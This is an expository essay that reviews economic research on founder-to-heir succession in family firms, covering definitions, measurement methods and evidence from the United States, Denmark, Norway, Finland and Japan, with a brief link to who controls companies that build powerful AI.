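# Passing control from founder to heir: what research on family firms shows, and how far it applies to control of a powerful AI

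## What passes from a founder to an heir

A family firm is a company in which one family holds enough votes to decide who runs it. Most begin with a founder who owns the business, sets its aims and manages it from day to day. When the founder retires or dies, other people have to take over those roles, a handover called succession. In this research, an heir is a relative by blood or marriage who takes over from the founder or an earlier family head, as owner, manager or both. Economists have studied succession for decades, mostly to find out whether profits rise or fall afterwards, and fewer have asked what happens to the founder's aims.

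### Ownership, control and management

Ownership is a claim on the firm's profits. Control is the power to choose its leaders and aims, and in a company it comes from votes. Management is the daily running of the business, led by a chief executive officer (CEO). *How do family ownership, control and management affect firm value?* (Villalonga and Amit, 2005) separates the three in a study of the largest American companies, because earlier work had mixed them.

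A hypothetical firm shows how a founder's ownership, voting control and management role can pass to different people. Suppose a toolmaker has 1,000 shares, all earning the same dividend. It has a dual-class structure, in which 800 shares carry one vote each and 200 carry ten. The founder owns all 200 ten-vote shares and 300 of the one-vote shares, and outside investors own the other 500. The founder therefore owns half the shares but casts 2,300 of the 2,800 votes, or 82%. The founder's will leaves the one-vote shares to a son and the ten-vote shares to a daughter. The daughter does not want to run a factory, so she appoints the production director, who is not a relative, as CEO.

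| | Share of profits | Share of votes | Runs the firm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Son | 30% | 11% | No |
| Daughter | 20% | 71% | No, but chooses who does |
| Outside investors | 50% | 18% | No |
| Production director | 0% | 0% | Yes |

The son inherits more money but has almost no say in the firm. The daughter can dismiss the new CEO whenever she likes, so a researcher who checked only whether the CEO belonged to the family would wrongly conclude that the firm had passed out of it.

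Dual-class shares are one of several devices that can give a family a larger share of the votes than of the equity. A family can also hold its stake through a chain of companies that it only partly owns (a pyramid), or sign an agreement to vote other people's shares. In 1994 Warren Buffett's company, Berkshire Hathaway, owned 14.8% of one class of Washington Post stock and let Donald Graham, of the controlling family, vote it. Villalonga and Amit found that families owned 16% of the equity on average in Fortune 500 firms with a founding family present between 1994 and 2000. Half of these firms used at least one such device, and the family's share of the votes exceeded its share of the equity by 17 percentage points on average.

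Founding families differ in how much ownership and management they keep. Bennedsen, Lu and Mehrotra (2025), in *What is a Family Firm and Why Does It Matter?*, describe the carmaker Suzuki, whose founding family has kept control even though its stake has averaged less than 1% for over 70 years. Osamu Suzuki, the long-serving chief executive, joined the family by marrying the eldest daughter of the company's second CEO. At the drug company Roche, the founding families own a large stake and sit on the board, but hired managers run the business. At Hermès, the family still has both ownership and management, with more than 70 relatives owning about 70% of the shares and a sixth-generation descendant as CEO.

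The three can also pass at different times. Domnisoru and Miller (2025), in *Planning for Family Succession*, traced Finnish business families through population and shareholder registers. They found that sons were ahead of daughters in shares and board seats well before the parent stepped down as CEO. Studies of performance usually date succession by the change of CEO, but that change can come years after the process began.

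The split changes who pays for a mistake. If a bad appointment costs the toolmaker $100 of profit, the daughter loses $20 and the other shareholders lose $80, even though she alone made the decision. Economists call this an agency problem. Companies with thousands of small owners have a different agency problem, because no owner has enough at stake to watch the managers. A controlling family has reason to watch them, but it can also use its votes to benefit itself at the other shareholders' expense.

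### Which firms and which heirs researchers count

Family firms make up nearly a quarter of large listed companies worldwide, according to the analysis in Mint's *A giant succession wave is coming for family businesses*. The share is one in 16 in America, one in seven in Europe and one in three in Asia. A firm qualified only if a family held at least 20% of its shares or votes and it had gone through at least one generational handover, which excludes companies still in their founders' hands.

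Looser definitions give much bigger numbers. Bennedsen and colleagues' survey puts family control at 54% of all public companies, using a mixture of sources from 2000, 2003 and 2023. The survey also shows how much stricter definitions lower the count. Under Villalonga and Amit's basic definition, a company qualifies if the founder or a relative is an officer, a director or the owner of 5% of the shares, and 37% of their Fortune 500 sample meets it. Requiring a succession within the family cuts that to 19%, and requiring several family members to be involved cuts it to 7%. In Denmark, one person or family owns more than half of the shares in over 95% of limited companies, most of them small and private. That figure falls to well under 25% if the definition also requires a family member in top management, two relatives involved and two generations.

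Researchers don't agree on how broadly to define a family firm. The same survey found at least 28 definitions in 122 papers, with ownership thresholds from a single share to more than half. Fewer than one in ten of these definitions requires an actual or intended handover. Under many of the others, Microsoft was a family firm while Bill Gates ran it, though none of his children has ever had a role there and the family never planned a succession.

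How a study defines a family firm can change its conclusion. A review chapter in *The SAGE Handbook of Family Business* (2020) cites Villalonga and Amit's finding that the link between family firms and performance turns from positive to negative when the definition excludes founder-led firms. A claim that family firms do well is therefore hard to interpret without knowing how many of them an heir has ever run.

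A voting threshold is a rough guide to control. *Corporate Control around the World*, which covers 42,720 listed firms in 127 countries, uses a simple test of whether one shareholder has more than 20% of the votes. It also uses the Shapley-Shubik index, a measure from game theory of how often a shareholder's votes turn a losing coalition into a winning one. If three shareholders hold 49%, 49% and 2% of the votes, any two of them make a majority, so the index gives each a third of the power, including the one with 2%.

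Studies also define "heir" differently. Pérez-González, in *Inherited Control and Firm Performance*, counts a succession in an American listed company as a family one if the new CEO is related to the departing CEO, to the founder or to a large shareholder. By this definition, 122 of his 335 successions went to family. Bennedsen, Nielsen and colleagues (2006), in *Inside the Family Firm*, used Danish civil records and looked only for a family tie to the departing CEO. A founder's granddaughter who took over from a hired manager would be an heir in the American study and an unrelated CEO in the Danish one.

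The heir is sometimes a spouse, sibling or other relative rather than a son or daughter. Relatives took over in 1,776 of the 5,334 Danish successions, and in slightly more than half of those cases the relative was not the departing CEO's child. Domnisoru and Miller separate children from other relatives in their Finnish data. They found that firms passed to other relatives did worse than firms under professional CEOs, while firms passed to children showed no consistent shortfall.

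### How researchers measure a handover

Suppose now that the toolmaker's daughter takes the CEO's job herself. In the founder's last year, the firm had assets of $50 million and an operating profit of $7 million. Its operating return on assets (OROA), which is operating profit divided by assets, was 14%. Three years later, the assets are unchanged and the profit is $6.5 million, so OROA is 13%. It has fallen by one percentage point, or about 7% of its earlier level. Papers in this field report both kinds of figure, which are easy to confuse.

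OROA is popular because it excludes interest payments and so does not depend on how much the firm has borrowed. Levels of OROA are harder to compare across studies than changes in it. The average was 14.0% in Pérez-González's American companies and 6.5% in the Danish ones, but the American figure uses profit before depreciation and the Danish figure uses profit after it.

The market-to-book ratio compares what investors will pay for a firm with the value in its accounts. Pérez-González takes the book value of assets, adds the market value of the shares, subtracts the book value of shareholders' equity and any deferred taxes, and divides the result by the book value of assets. If the toolmaker has assets with a book value of $50 million, shares with a market value of $55 million, book equity of $30 million and deferred taxes of $1 million, the ratio is (50 + 55 − 30 − 1) / 50, or 1.48, which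 is also the average in his sample in the year before a succession. A ratio above 1 means that investors see value that is not in the accounts, such as a brand or the prospect of growth.

The ratio can't be used for most private firms because calculating it requires a share price. It also changes with market sentiment, which is a concern for Villalonga and Amit's study because its data cover the boom of the late 1990s.

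A drop from 14% to 13% proves little by itself, because steel may have become more expensive for every toolmaker in the country. Difference-in-differences accounts for this by comparing the change at the heir's firm with the change at similar firms that appointed unrelated CEOs. If those firms went from 14% to 14.5% over the same years, the heir's firm lost 1 point while the others gained 0.5, so the estimated effect of choosing the heir is −1.5 points. The comparison removes the effect of anything that stays fixed within a firm, such as its location, and anything that affects both groups equally.

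The method fails when families choose heirs for reasons connected with the firm's future. A founder who knows that the business is about to decline may be unable to attract a good outsider and may hand it to a child, who is then blamed for the decline. Before the succession, the Danish firms that chose relatives were already much smaller than the rest, with average assets of $1.4 million against $8.0 million, and more profitable, with an OROA of 7.4% against 6.1%. Unusually high profits tend to fall whoever is in charge. Even when researchers match firms on past profits, they cannot account for what only the family knew.

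The ideal experiment would assign CEOs by lottery. The next best method uses an instrumental variable, a chance event that affects performance only by shifting who becomes CEO. In the Danish study, Bennedsen and colleagues used the sex of the departing CEO's first child. A relative took over in 39.0% of cases when the firstborn was a boy and in 29.4% when it was a girl. They could then compare firms by the sex of the firstborn, regardless of which CEO each firm had chosen. As an invented example, suppose OROA fell by 0.24 points more in the firms with a firstborn son. Those firms had 9.6 more family successions per hundred, so each extra succession would account for a drop of 0.24 / 0.096, or 2.5 points, on average.

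These findings depend on the assumption that the firstborn's sex affects profits only through the choice of successor. No data can prove this, but the two groups of Danish firms were similar at the handover in size, profitability, the CEO's divorce rate and the number of children. There is still some reason for caution, because Domnisoru and Miller found that self-employed parents in Finland had about 2.6% more children when the first was a girl, which could slightly alter the family and the pool of possible heirs.

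A bigger limitation is that the estimate describes only families that would appoint a relative if the eldest child were a boy and an outsider if the eldest were a girl. It leaves out families in which the founder would have chosen one of the children either way, and these may well include the most determined dynasties.

### Running the firm well and wanting the same things

OROA and the market-to-book ratio help show whether the heir runs the firm as well as the founder did, or as well as an outsider would. Whether the heir wants what the founder wanted is a separate question, but people often confuse the two when they call a succession successful.

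The toolmaker's founder might have kept an old foundry open for the sake of the town. If the daughter closed it and OROA rose to 16%, she would have outperformed her parent on the usual measure while abandoning something the founder cared about. If she instead kept it open through a slump and OROA fell to 12%, she would look like a poor manager in the data, even though she had done exactly what the founder would have done. OROA could also fall because she shared all the founder's aims but managed badly, so researchers can't use profit figures to distinguish loyalty from incompetence.

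The Danish team tested whether family CEOs earned lower profits because they preferred safety. If so, their firms should have gone bankrupt or into liquidation less often than others, but they did not. This is evidence against a preference for safety, though family CEOs may have had other aims, such as prestige. The comparison is also with unrelated CEOs, so it can't show whether heirs shared the founder's aims.

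The definitions do not help much either. The criterion closest to aims is what the 2025 survey calls embeddedness, the degree to which a family's preferences shape the firm's policies. It appears in 14% of the definitions, and the few researchers who apply it systematically often just count the relatives who work in the business, which reveals little about what those relatives want.

An heir's ability also matters for managing the firm, while her aims matter for how she uses her votes. An heir who cannot manage can hire someone who can, as the daughter did in the first version of the story. That may save the profits, but she still holds 71% of the votes and can still change the firm's purposes.

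Both questions arise for artificial intelligence because a founder can personally control a company that builds powerful AI systems, and that control could pass to relatives much as it does in other firms. Elon Musk's reported remark about his children is one example. An heir's aims might matter even more at such a company than at a toolmaker, because a capable AI system could supply much of the ability the heir lacked.

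## How firms perform after an heir takes over

Firms that pass to an heir usually earn less over the next few years than comparable firms that appoint an unrelated CEO. Economists have found this gap in American, Danish and Norwegian data, but in Finland, firms taken over by the outgoing CEO's own children showed no systematic shortfall. Estimates of the gap range from about one percentage point of operating return on assets to more than twelve, and the largest apply to a small minority of successions.

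### Heirs at American listed companies

Pérez-González compared average performance in the three years before and after each of his 335 American handovers. The 122 companies that appointed a relative did not differ detectably from the other 213 in OROA, market-to-book ratio or size before the handover. The heirs were younger than the unrelated CEOs, with an average age of 43 compared with 51.

OROA then fell by 1.9 percentage points under the heirs and rose by 0.2 points under the unrelated CEOs. The gap of 2.1 points is about a seventh of these companies' earlier OROA, in line with the 14% shortfall that Pérez-González gives as his main result. The change in the market-to-book ratio was 0.24 lower under heirs than under unrelated CEOs, which is 16% of the starting average of 1.48.

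The companies that chose heirs might already have been declining faster, so Pérez-González checked how both groups performed before the handover. Compared with similar firms, performance fell by 1.7 points where an heir was about to take over and by 0.9 points elsewhere, a difference that could easily be chance. The gap after the handover grew to 2.7 points when he controlled for size, ownership and earlier results. It stayed at 2.1 points when he included only the 265 companies in which a family owned at least 5% of the shares.

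Share prices give weaker evidence. When a company announced an unrelated CEO, its shares rose 1.7% more than the overall market's movement would predict, while the announcement of an heir had no detectable effect. Most of that difference came from 40 outside hires, whose arrival lifted the shares by 4.8%. Every heir already worked at the company, and the share-price response to heirs was not reliably different from the response to unrelated insiders. Investors may also have known for years that a son or daughter would take over, in which case the price already reflected it. Over the three years after a handover, shares in companies with unrelated CEOs beat the benchmarks by 18% to 29%, while shares in companies with heirs did not detectably beat them.

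Pérez-González began with companies that were on the stock market in 1994 and had existed since before 1971, then searched for successions between 1980 and 2001. A company that an heir or an outsider bankrupted in 1985 therefore could not appear in his data. His 335 companies made up about 7% of American listed companies outside finance and utilities. Each had a large shareholder, a founder in a senior role or several relatives among its directors, officers and shareholders. He warns that his results represent only these firms.

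He also dropped cases in which the old or the new CEO had lasted less than two years, and Bennedsen and colleagues applied a similar rule in Denmark. The rule makes it easier to link a firm's results to one person, but it could also make unrelated CEOs look better than they are, which neither he nor Bennedsen and colleagues tested for. If families dismiss a failing outsider within a year but give a failing son five, the data will exclude the worst outsiders but include the worst sons.

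### A fall in profit or a gain forgone

The American heirs' firms became less profitable, but part of that decline happened across their industries. Both teams therefore also measured each firm's OROA relative to the rest of its industry in the same year. They then compared each firm with others that had similar profits just before the handover, to allow for unusually high or low profits returning to normal.

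The table shows how the average firm's OROA changed, in percentage points, between the three years before the handover and the three years after. Small mismatches in the last column come from rounding.

| | Heirs | Unrelated CEOs | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States, unadjusted | −1.88 | +0.21 | −2.09 |
| United States, adjusted for industry | −1.14 | +1.00 | −2.13 |
| United States, adjusted for industry and past profits | −0.59 | +1.46 | −2.05 |
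| Denmark, unadjusted | −1.20 | +0.35 | −1.54 |
| Denmark, adjusted for industry | −0.10 | +1.32 | −1.41 |
| Denmark, adjusted for industry and past profits | +0.09 | +1.07 | −0.98 |

After the adjustments, almost all of the 1.4-point gap in Denmark comes from improvement under unrelated CEOs. Firms that heirs took over had been earning 0.8 points more than their industries, and three years later they were still 0.7 points ahead. Firms that unrelated CEOs took over went from 0.9 points behind to 0.5 points ahead. The American market-to-book figures show a similar pattern. After both adjustments, the ratio rose by 0.25 under unrelated CEOs and hardly changed under heirs.

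In Denmark, firms mostly kept their place in their industry after an heir took over. The finding that heirs reduce performance means that the family and the other shareholders might have earned more under someone else. A founder who wants the firm to survive may not mind that much, but an outside investor with no attachment to the family probably will.

Firms that chose heirs may not have been able to get all of the missed gain by appointing unrelated CEOs instead. The Danish firms that appointed unrelated CEOs had been doing badly, and such firms often recover whoever takes charge. When Bennedsen and colleagues adjusted for past profits, the gap shrank from 1.4 points to 1.0, so such recovery may explain roughly 30% of it. In America the same adjustment made little difference because the two groups had started with similar profits.

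An unrelated CEO could also raise profits by breaking the founder's implicit contracts, unwritten promises such as job security in return for loyalty. The profit gap between unrelated CEOs and heirs would then partly reflect a difference in aims. Pérez-González found that unrelated CEOs were no more likely than heirs to cut jobs relative to assets or to sell off property and equipment. This makes broken promises a less likely source of the extra profit, at least where jobs are concerned, but the finding does not show whether the heirs shared the founder's aims.

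### What the firstborn's sex adds

The family's private knowledge can still bias the comparison, sometimes in the heir's favor. A founder who expects an easy few years might feel safe appointing a son, while one who sees trouble coming might hire an experienced outsider. The simple comparison would then understate how much choosing the son hurt the firm.

Bennedsen and colleagues avoided this problem by using the sex of the CEO's firstborn as their instrument. Having a firstborn boy rather than a girl raised the share of family successions from 29.4% to 39.0%. The increase came entirely from the CEO's own children, who took over in 23.5% of cases when the firstborn was a boy and 12.7% when the firstborn was a girl. The share going to spouses, siblings and other relatives barely changed. More than 80% of the firstborns were born before 1980, when few parents could find out a baby's sex before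 birth, so the parents are unlikely to have chosen it.

OROA relative to the industry fell by 1.2 points more in the firms with a firstborn boy, regardless of who became CEO. With controls for the firm's size, age and earlier profits, the difference was 0.8 to 0.9 points.

The firstborn's sex changed the type of successor in only about one firm in ten, so dividing by 0.096 gives the effect in each of those firms:

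1.2 / 0.096 = 12.5 points

0.8 / 0.096 = 8.3 points

Using unrounded figures, the team estimates 12.6 points without controls and about 9 with them. They also tried other instruments, including the number of sons and the share of sons among the children. These two are less convincing because parents can have more children in the hope of a boy, and because a CEO with several sons has more candidates to choose from. Another instrument was the death of the outgoing CEO in the year of the handover. Families rarely control when that happens, but a death can damage a firm in ways unrelated to the successor.

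The next table collects the results. The ranges are 95% confidence intervals calculated from the standard errors in the 2006 paper.

| Method | Estimated shortfall under family CEOs (points of OROA) | 95% range |
|---|---|---|
| Simple comparison, no controls | 1.4 | 0.7 to 2.2 |
| Simple comparison, with controls | 0.8 | 0.1 to 1.5 |
| Firstborn's sex, no controls | 12.6 | 4.2 to 21.0 |
| Firstborn's sex, with controls and both adjustments | 8.9 | 1.3 to 16.4 |
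| Share of sons among the children | 8.1 | 0.6 to 15.6 |
| Number of sons | 6.1 | 0.2 to 11.9 |
| Death of the outgoing CEO | 3.7 | 1.0 to 6.5 |

This helps to explain why the paper has two headline numbers. The text reports a reduction of "at least six percentage points", the smallest estimate from any of the instruments based on children. The abstract has "at least four". The paper gives no calculation for that figure, but it is close to the estimate from deaths and to the bottom of the range for the firstborn's sex without controls. Bennedsen and colleagues kept "at least four" in the abstract of the version that *The Quarterly Journal of Economics* published in 2007.

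The Danish evidence that firms earned less under family CEOs is fairly strong, but the evidence that they earned nine points less is weaker. Average OROA in the sample was 6.5%, so a typical firm that lost 8.9 points would be making a loss. A drop that large is more plausible given how much profits varied among these small companies. The standard errors imply a standard deviation of about 15 points, so 8.9 points would be a bit over half a standard deviation. Still, the ranges around the larger estimates are so wide that the true figure could be close to the simple comparison.

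These estimates also measure only the gap in profitability between firms run by a relative and similar firms run by someone else. The team describes family CEOs as causing a "decline" in profitability, but the instrumental-variable method can't show whether profits fell under the heir or rose under the outsider.

The team found no detectable difference before the handover in how profits changed between firms with firstborn boys and those with firstborn girls, as expected if the firstborn's sex affects profits only through the succession. They also found no sign that the heirs' firms caught up in later years, and took this as evidence of permanent harm. This second check is much less informative, because its range runs from a further loss of 16 points to a gain of nearly 8, so the heirs' firms could have recovered almost completely.

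### Families that would have chosen an heir anyway

The percentages for firstborn boys and girls also show how few families the estimate describes. If no family does the reverse and picks a relative only when the firstborn is a girl, the Danish firms fall into these groups:

- 29.4% would appoint a relative whatever the sex of the first child.
- 61.0% would appoint an unrelated CEO in either case.
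- 9.6% would appoint a relative after a firstborn boy and an unrelated CEO after a firstborn girl.

The estimates based on the firstborn's sex apply to the 9.6% of firms whose choice between a relative and an outsider depended on it. Among firms that had a firstborn boy and appointed a relative, three in four would have appointed a relative even if the first child had been a girl. Across all the family successions in which the outgoing CEO had children, about 15% depended on the firstborn's sex. Nobody can identify those firms individually, because we can't observe whom a family would have appointed if its first child had been of the other sex.

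In families that would have chosen an heir anyway, the children may have spent years preparing for the job, or the founder may have refused to look at better candidates. The instrument can't be used to measure the effect on profits in these families, which could be smaller or larger than 9 points.

Bennedsen and colleagues tried to show that heirs who got the job because of birth order were much like other heirs. Among relatives who became CEO, 27% of the firstborn sons had attended college, against 28% of the rest, and the two groups were about equally likely to have been a CEO before. This is only mild support, because many firstborn sons would have got the job anyway, and the comparison doesn't separate them from those who got it because of birth order.

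In the same paper, the average family CEO was 17 percentage points less likely than an unrelated CEO to have attended college. For the heirs whose appointment depended on the firstborn's sex, the estimated gap was 31 points. The estimates are too imprecise to establish that the two gaps differ, but these heirs may have been unusually weak candidates. If they were, the 9-point figure would exaggerate how much a typical family succession hurts a firm's performance.

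The effect may also depend on the type of business. In industries where family successions were common, the estimated shortfall was 5.1 points, and the true shortfall could have been zero. The estimate was 12.1 points in fast-growing industries and 15.7 in industries with highly educated workers. Families may be more willing to appoint heirs where an heir can do the job well, and estimates based on the firstborn's sex give those families less weight.

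### Founders and their descendants

Comparing heirs with outsiders doesn't show how either would compare with the founder. According to Pérez-González, Villalonga and Amit's study of Fortune 500 companies found that founding families added to a company's market value only while the founder was still active as an executive or director, and that companies with a descendant as CEO were worth less.

Villalonga and Amit compared different companies with one another, so their finding does not mean that a company lost value when a descendant took over. Very few founders build a business that reaches the Fortune 500, and some of that success would probably fade under any successor. A founder's company is also likely to be younger than a descendant's. Pérez-González cites a 1988 study by Randall Morck and colleagues in which management by the founding family was associated with higher valuations in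 young firms and lower ones in old firms.

Founders can also stay too long, so an heir may take over from a founder who is past their best. A 1985 study by Bruce Johnson and colleagues found that share prices tended to rise when a founder who was still CEO died suddenly. Pérez-González found something similar in 12 sudden deaths of CEOs who belonged to the founding family or owned a large stake. The shares rose in ten of the cases, and the average gain was 6.6%. Investors may have expected better management or thought that someone could now buy the company.

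There is less evidence on later generations. About 40 of Pérez-González's heirs belonged to the third generation or beyond, counting from the first relative who worked at the company. Their firms did 2.2 points worse on OROA than firms passing to the second generation. A difference this big would turn up by chance about 6% of the time, so it only modestly supports the old saying that families go from shirtsleeves to shirtsleeves in three generations.

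*Family Firm Succession and Performance* uses a 2007 Census Bureau survey of more than half a million American businesses, nearly all of them far smaller than a listed company. Family businesses as a whole had lower sales and fewer employees, but those with a second-generation owner-manager performed better and those with a founder in charge performed worse. This is the reverse of the finding for large listed companies. The survey covers a single year, so it can't show how a business's performance changed after a handover. Businesses that reach the second generation have also outlived many others, which may explain part of their advantage.

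### New evidence from Norway and Finland

The most recent studies come from two other Nordic countries, and their findings about the founder's children conflict. *Underperformance in Family Successions* (Kustec, Ostergaard and Sasson, 2025) followed 2,372 family-controlled firms in Norway for five years before and after a handover. It compared them with 2,580 firms that would not change CEO until at least six years later. Each group of new CEOs could therefore be compared with firms where the old CEO was still in charge, a baseline that the American and Danish comparisons lack.

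Kustec and colleagues again found that family successors did worse on average than unrelated ones, although heirs who had recently worked outside the family business did about as well as unrelated CEOs. They also used ownership records to exclude the roughly 30% of CEO changes at Norwegian family firms in which the family's stake fell below the third of shares needed to block major decisions. The stake usually fell to almost nothing because the family had sold the firm. Such sales are a problem for earlier work, because a researcher without ownership records would count each one as the appointment of an unrelated CEO and might credit the CEO with improvements the new owner had made.

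The Danish researchers lacked detailed ownership data, so they repeated their analysis using only firms where a relative of the outgoing CEO stayed on the board. The estimated shortfall was 9.0 points, almost the same as before. Together with the Norwegian result, this makes it unlikely that sales of family firms explain the whole gap.

The Finnish shortfall appeared only among relatives other than the outgoing CEO's children. This is harder to reconcile with the Danish results, since Domnisoru and Miller also used both difference-in-differences and instrumental variables. The Danish estimates were largest for the CEO's children, who did not systematically underperform in Finland. Including spouses and siblings could have lowered the Danish average, but it can't explain the Danish instrumental-variable estimate, because a firstborn boy raised only the chance that one of the CEO's children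 would take over.

The timing of handovers may be part of the answer. In Finland, children tended to take over when a parent retired or died, while other relatives and unrelated CEOs were more likely to take over when the CEO left early. An early exit can be a sign of trouble, so some of the other relatives may have had a harder job. The Danish estimate also has a wide margin of error, so the true effect could be much smaller. Domnisoru and Miller also found that in small Finnish firms with no formal board or CEO, handovers within the family were associated with higher sales, more assets and more employees.

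Profit is also only one measure of how well an heir runs a firm. A team that included Bennedsen used the firstborn's sex to study patents. Their summary on EIX, a website about entrepreneurship research, reports that appointing a family CEO increased the number of patents around the time of succession. Pérez-González had found little sign of this kind of investment in his American companies. Heirs there took over firms that spent less on research, and they did not raise that spending significantly faster than unrelated CEOs did. Patents can take years to earn anything, so an heir who invested in new products could still look like a poor manager when judged on three years of accounts.

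## Why heirs often run firms less well

Economists have proposed several reasons why profits tend to be lower under heirs. A founder has only a few children, so the best of them may be less able than the best outsider. Children who expect to be rich may have less reason to work hard. Many heirs have worked only at the family firm. These explanations concern how well an heir runs the business, not whether the heir shares the founder's aims.

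### A small pool of candidates

The children of people who are extreme in some trait are usually less extreme themselves. Francis Galton described this pattern, called regression to the mean, in a study of height in 1886. To apply it to running a company, measure ability in standard deviations above or below the population average, and assume that it follows a bell curve. Let r be the correlation between a parent's ability and a child's. Then:

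expected ability of the heir = r × ability of the founder

spread among the children of equally able founders = √(1 − r²)

If r were 1, every child would be exactly as able as the parent, and if it were 0, you couldn't predict the child's ability from the parent's at all.

Suppose, for illustration, that r is 0.4 and the founder's ability is 3 standard deviations above average. About one person in 740 is at least that able. The expected ability of each child is 0.4 × 3, or 1.2 standard deviations above average. The spread is √(1 − 0.16), or 0.92, so only about one child in 40 would be at least as able as the founder.

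A founder with three children can choose the best of them. The best of three independent draws from a bell curve is on average 0.85 standard deviations above the mean, which gives 1.2 + 0.85 × 0.92, or 1.98. The table compares this with the best of 100 or 1,000 random people from the population.

| Candidate | Expected ability (standard deviations above average) |
|---|---|
| Founder | 3.00 |
| Eldest child | 1.20 |
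| Best of three children, if independent | 1.98 |
| Best of three children, if siblings are alike | 1.80 |
| Best of 100 outsiders | 2.51 |
| Best of 1,000 outsiders | 3.24 |

Siblings share a second parent and usually a home, so their abilities are more alike than the founder's ability alone would make them. In this example, the founder's ability alone would produce a correlation of 0.16 between siblings. If the true correlation is 0.5, the spread of ability within the family is √(1 − 0.5), or 0.71, and the expected ability of the best child falls to 1.80.

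Even the best of 100 outsiders is less able than this founder, so a decline after the founder leaves is not evidence that the family chose badly. The example also shows how much a family can lose by always choosing the eldest, since you could expect to match the eldest child by taking the best of five or six people chosen at random. Pérez-González quotes Warren Buffett making a similar point, comparing inherited control to picking an Olympic team from the eldest sons of past gold medalists.

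A large pool helps less if the board can't tell who is best. If the board's judgment of strangers had a correlation of 0.7 with their true ability, its favorite from 100 outsiders would have an expected ability of 0.7 × 2.51, or 1.76. That is slightly worse than the best of three children, provided the parents judge their own children accurately. But most outside candidates for CEO have already beaten many rivals to reach a senior job, so the real pool is stronger than the random sample in the table.

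Families often narrow their choice of successor by passing over daughters. Domnisoru and Miller studied Finnish family firms in male-dominated industries whose CEOs had both sons and daughters. The daughters were 26 percentage points less likely than their brothers to take over, although daughters of Finnish business owners had more schooling on average than sons. If the founder in the example has two sons and a daughter and considers only the sons, the expected ability of the best candidate drops from 1.98 to 1.72.

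Considering a relative doesn't have to hurt a firm. Domnisoru and Miller cite Hamilton and colleagues (2023), who modeled CEO turnover at listed American companies and estimated that a ban on hiring relatives would lower profits. Relatives widen the choice of candidates where good professionals are scarce, and an outsider has to be better than them to get the job. The small pool of relatives is a problem mainly when the family doesn't seriously consider anyone else.

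### The heirs behind the American shortfall

Pérez-González used CEOs' colleges to test whether families appointed some heirs regardless of ability. An unrelated CEO who went to an undistinguished college must usually have proved their ability since then to be appointed, but an heir may not have had to. If families do appoint some heirs this way, a CEO's college should predict performance among heirs but not among unrelated CEOs.

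He counted a college as selective if the 1980 *Barron's Profiles of American Colleges* rated it "very competitive" or better, which 189 colleges were. The standard was not especially high, because these colleges mainly considered applicants from the top half of their high school class.

The next table shows the average change in OROA in the three years after the handover, adjusted for industry and past profits.

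| | Number of CEOs | Change in OROA (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Heirs from selective colleges | 68 | +1.00 |
| Heirs from less selective colleges | 54 | −2.59 |
| All unrelated CEOs | 213 | +1.46 |

Heirs from less selective colleges account for nearly all of the American shortfall. Before the adjustments, OROA fell by 4.3 points under these heirs, more than a quarter of its earlier level, and it fell at 40 of their 54 companies. Pérez-González estimates that both OROA and the market-to-book ratio ended around 25% lower than at companies with unrelated CEOs. He found no significant gap for heirs from selective colleges, and no decline under unrelated CEOs who went to less selective ones.

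Unrelated CEOs did not owe their advantage to a better education. Only 34% of them had attended a selective college, compared with 56% of the heirs. The two groups of heirs were almost the same age when they took over and had similar amounts of work experience.

The method has some weaknesses. Pérez-González put CEOs in the less selective group if they had studied abroad or he couldn't find their college. Eight of the 54 heirs were classified this way. Leaving such cases out made the gap larger, so they did not create it. The heirs from less selective colleges also tended to take over smaller and more profitable companies. He adjusted for past profits, but these companies may have differed in other ways.

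Heirs from the 33 most competitive colleges did no better than heirs from the 104 colleges that barely qualified as selective. The first group had only 22 heirs and the second only 31, so the study could easily have missed a real difference. Still, the results suggest that a family could avoid most of the damage by turning down its weakest candidates without having to find a brilliant one.

Under heirs from less selective colleges, production costs rose by 3 cents more per dollar of sales than under other heirs, and annual sales growth slowed by 7 percentage points. The cost result is borderline, since a difference that large would arise by chance about 6% of the time. These heirs did not keep more workers relative to the company's assets than other heirs did, which makes it less likely that they were giving up profit to protect jobs and more likely that they were managing worse.

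Getting into a selective college takes effort as well as talent, so Pérez-González can't tell whether the weaker heirs had less ability, as regression to the mean predicts, or less drive.

### Inherited wealth and effort

The steel magnate Andrew Carnegie wrote in 1891 that a parent who leaves a son enormous wealth usually deadens the son's talents. Economists know this as the Carnegie conjecture, from the title of a 1993 paper by Douglas Holtz-Eakin, David Joulfaian and Harvey Rosen. By the same reasoning, heirs to a firm might work less hard once they are in charge, or prepare less because they know the job will be theirs.

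Heirs usually own more of the firm than other CEOs do, which is a problem for the first version. In Norwegian family firms, Kustec and colleagues found that family CEOs owned 40% to 50% of the company on average, while unrelated CEOs owned about 20%. In the American sample, incoming heirs owned 11.2% and unrelated CEOs 2.2%. An heir who neglects the business therefore loses more money than a hired manager would.

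An heir who owns more of the company gains more when profits rise, but a rich heir may not care much about becoming richer, and an heir whose family controls the votes is harder to dismiss. Pérez-González found no detectable link between how much of the company a new CEO owned and how its profits changed. Ownership could still matter, because the effects of greater rewards and greater security could cancel each other out.

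Domnisoru and Miller cite Nicholas Bloom and John Van Reenen's argument that an eldest son who is sure of the job has less reason to develop his skills. The Finnish data partly fit this argument. Sons who took over family firms had less formal education than professional CEOs, but daughters who took over did not differ detectably from the professionals. Daughters had more schooling than their brothers in every type of family, and the gap was particularly large among the children of family-firm CEOs.

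Less schooling does not necessarily mean less effort. The sons of family-firm CEOs started formal work earlier than other sons, so they may have been learning the business while their sisters were studying. None of these studies measured how hard heirs worked, so the Carnegie conjecture has the least direct evidence of the main explanations.

### Adopted heirs in Japan

Some Japanese families widen the small pool of heirs by adopting an adult to take over the business. *Adoptive expectations* (Mehrotra, Morck and colleagues, 2013) studied nearly all the firms listed in Japan between 1949 and 1970, and followed them until 2000. About 10% of successors were sons-in-law, adopted sons or both.

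Adult adoption is common in Japan. Of the 80,790 adoptions registered there in 2000, 98% were of adults. The adoptee, usually a man, agrees to carry on the family's name in return for an inheritance, and often marries one of the daughters. Families like to recruit star managers and graduates of elite universities.

A family may go as far as passing over a biological son for adopted ones, as happened at the construction company Kajima. Its first CEO after the war, Morinosuke Kajima, was himself a son-in-law whom the family had adopted. He chose two adopted sons, both married to his daughters, as CEO and chairman. His biological son later became CEO, but for a shorter time than either of them.

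Mehrotra and colleagues found that firms run by adopted heirs and sons-in-law did better than those run by blood heirs, and roughly as well as those still run by their founders. You would expect this if families had been held back by having few candidates to choose from. But blood heirs also did better than professional managers running family firms, the opposite of the usual result in America and Denmark.

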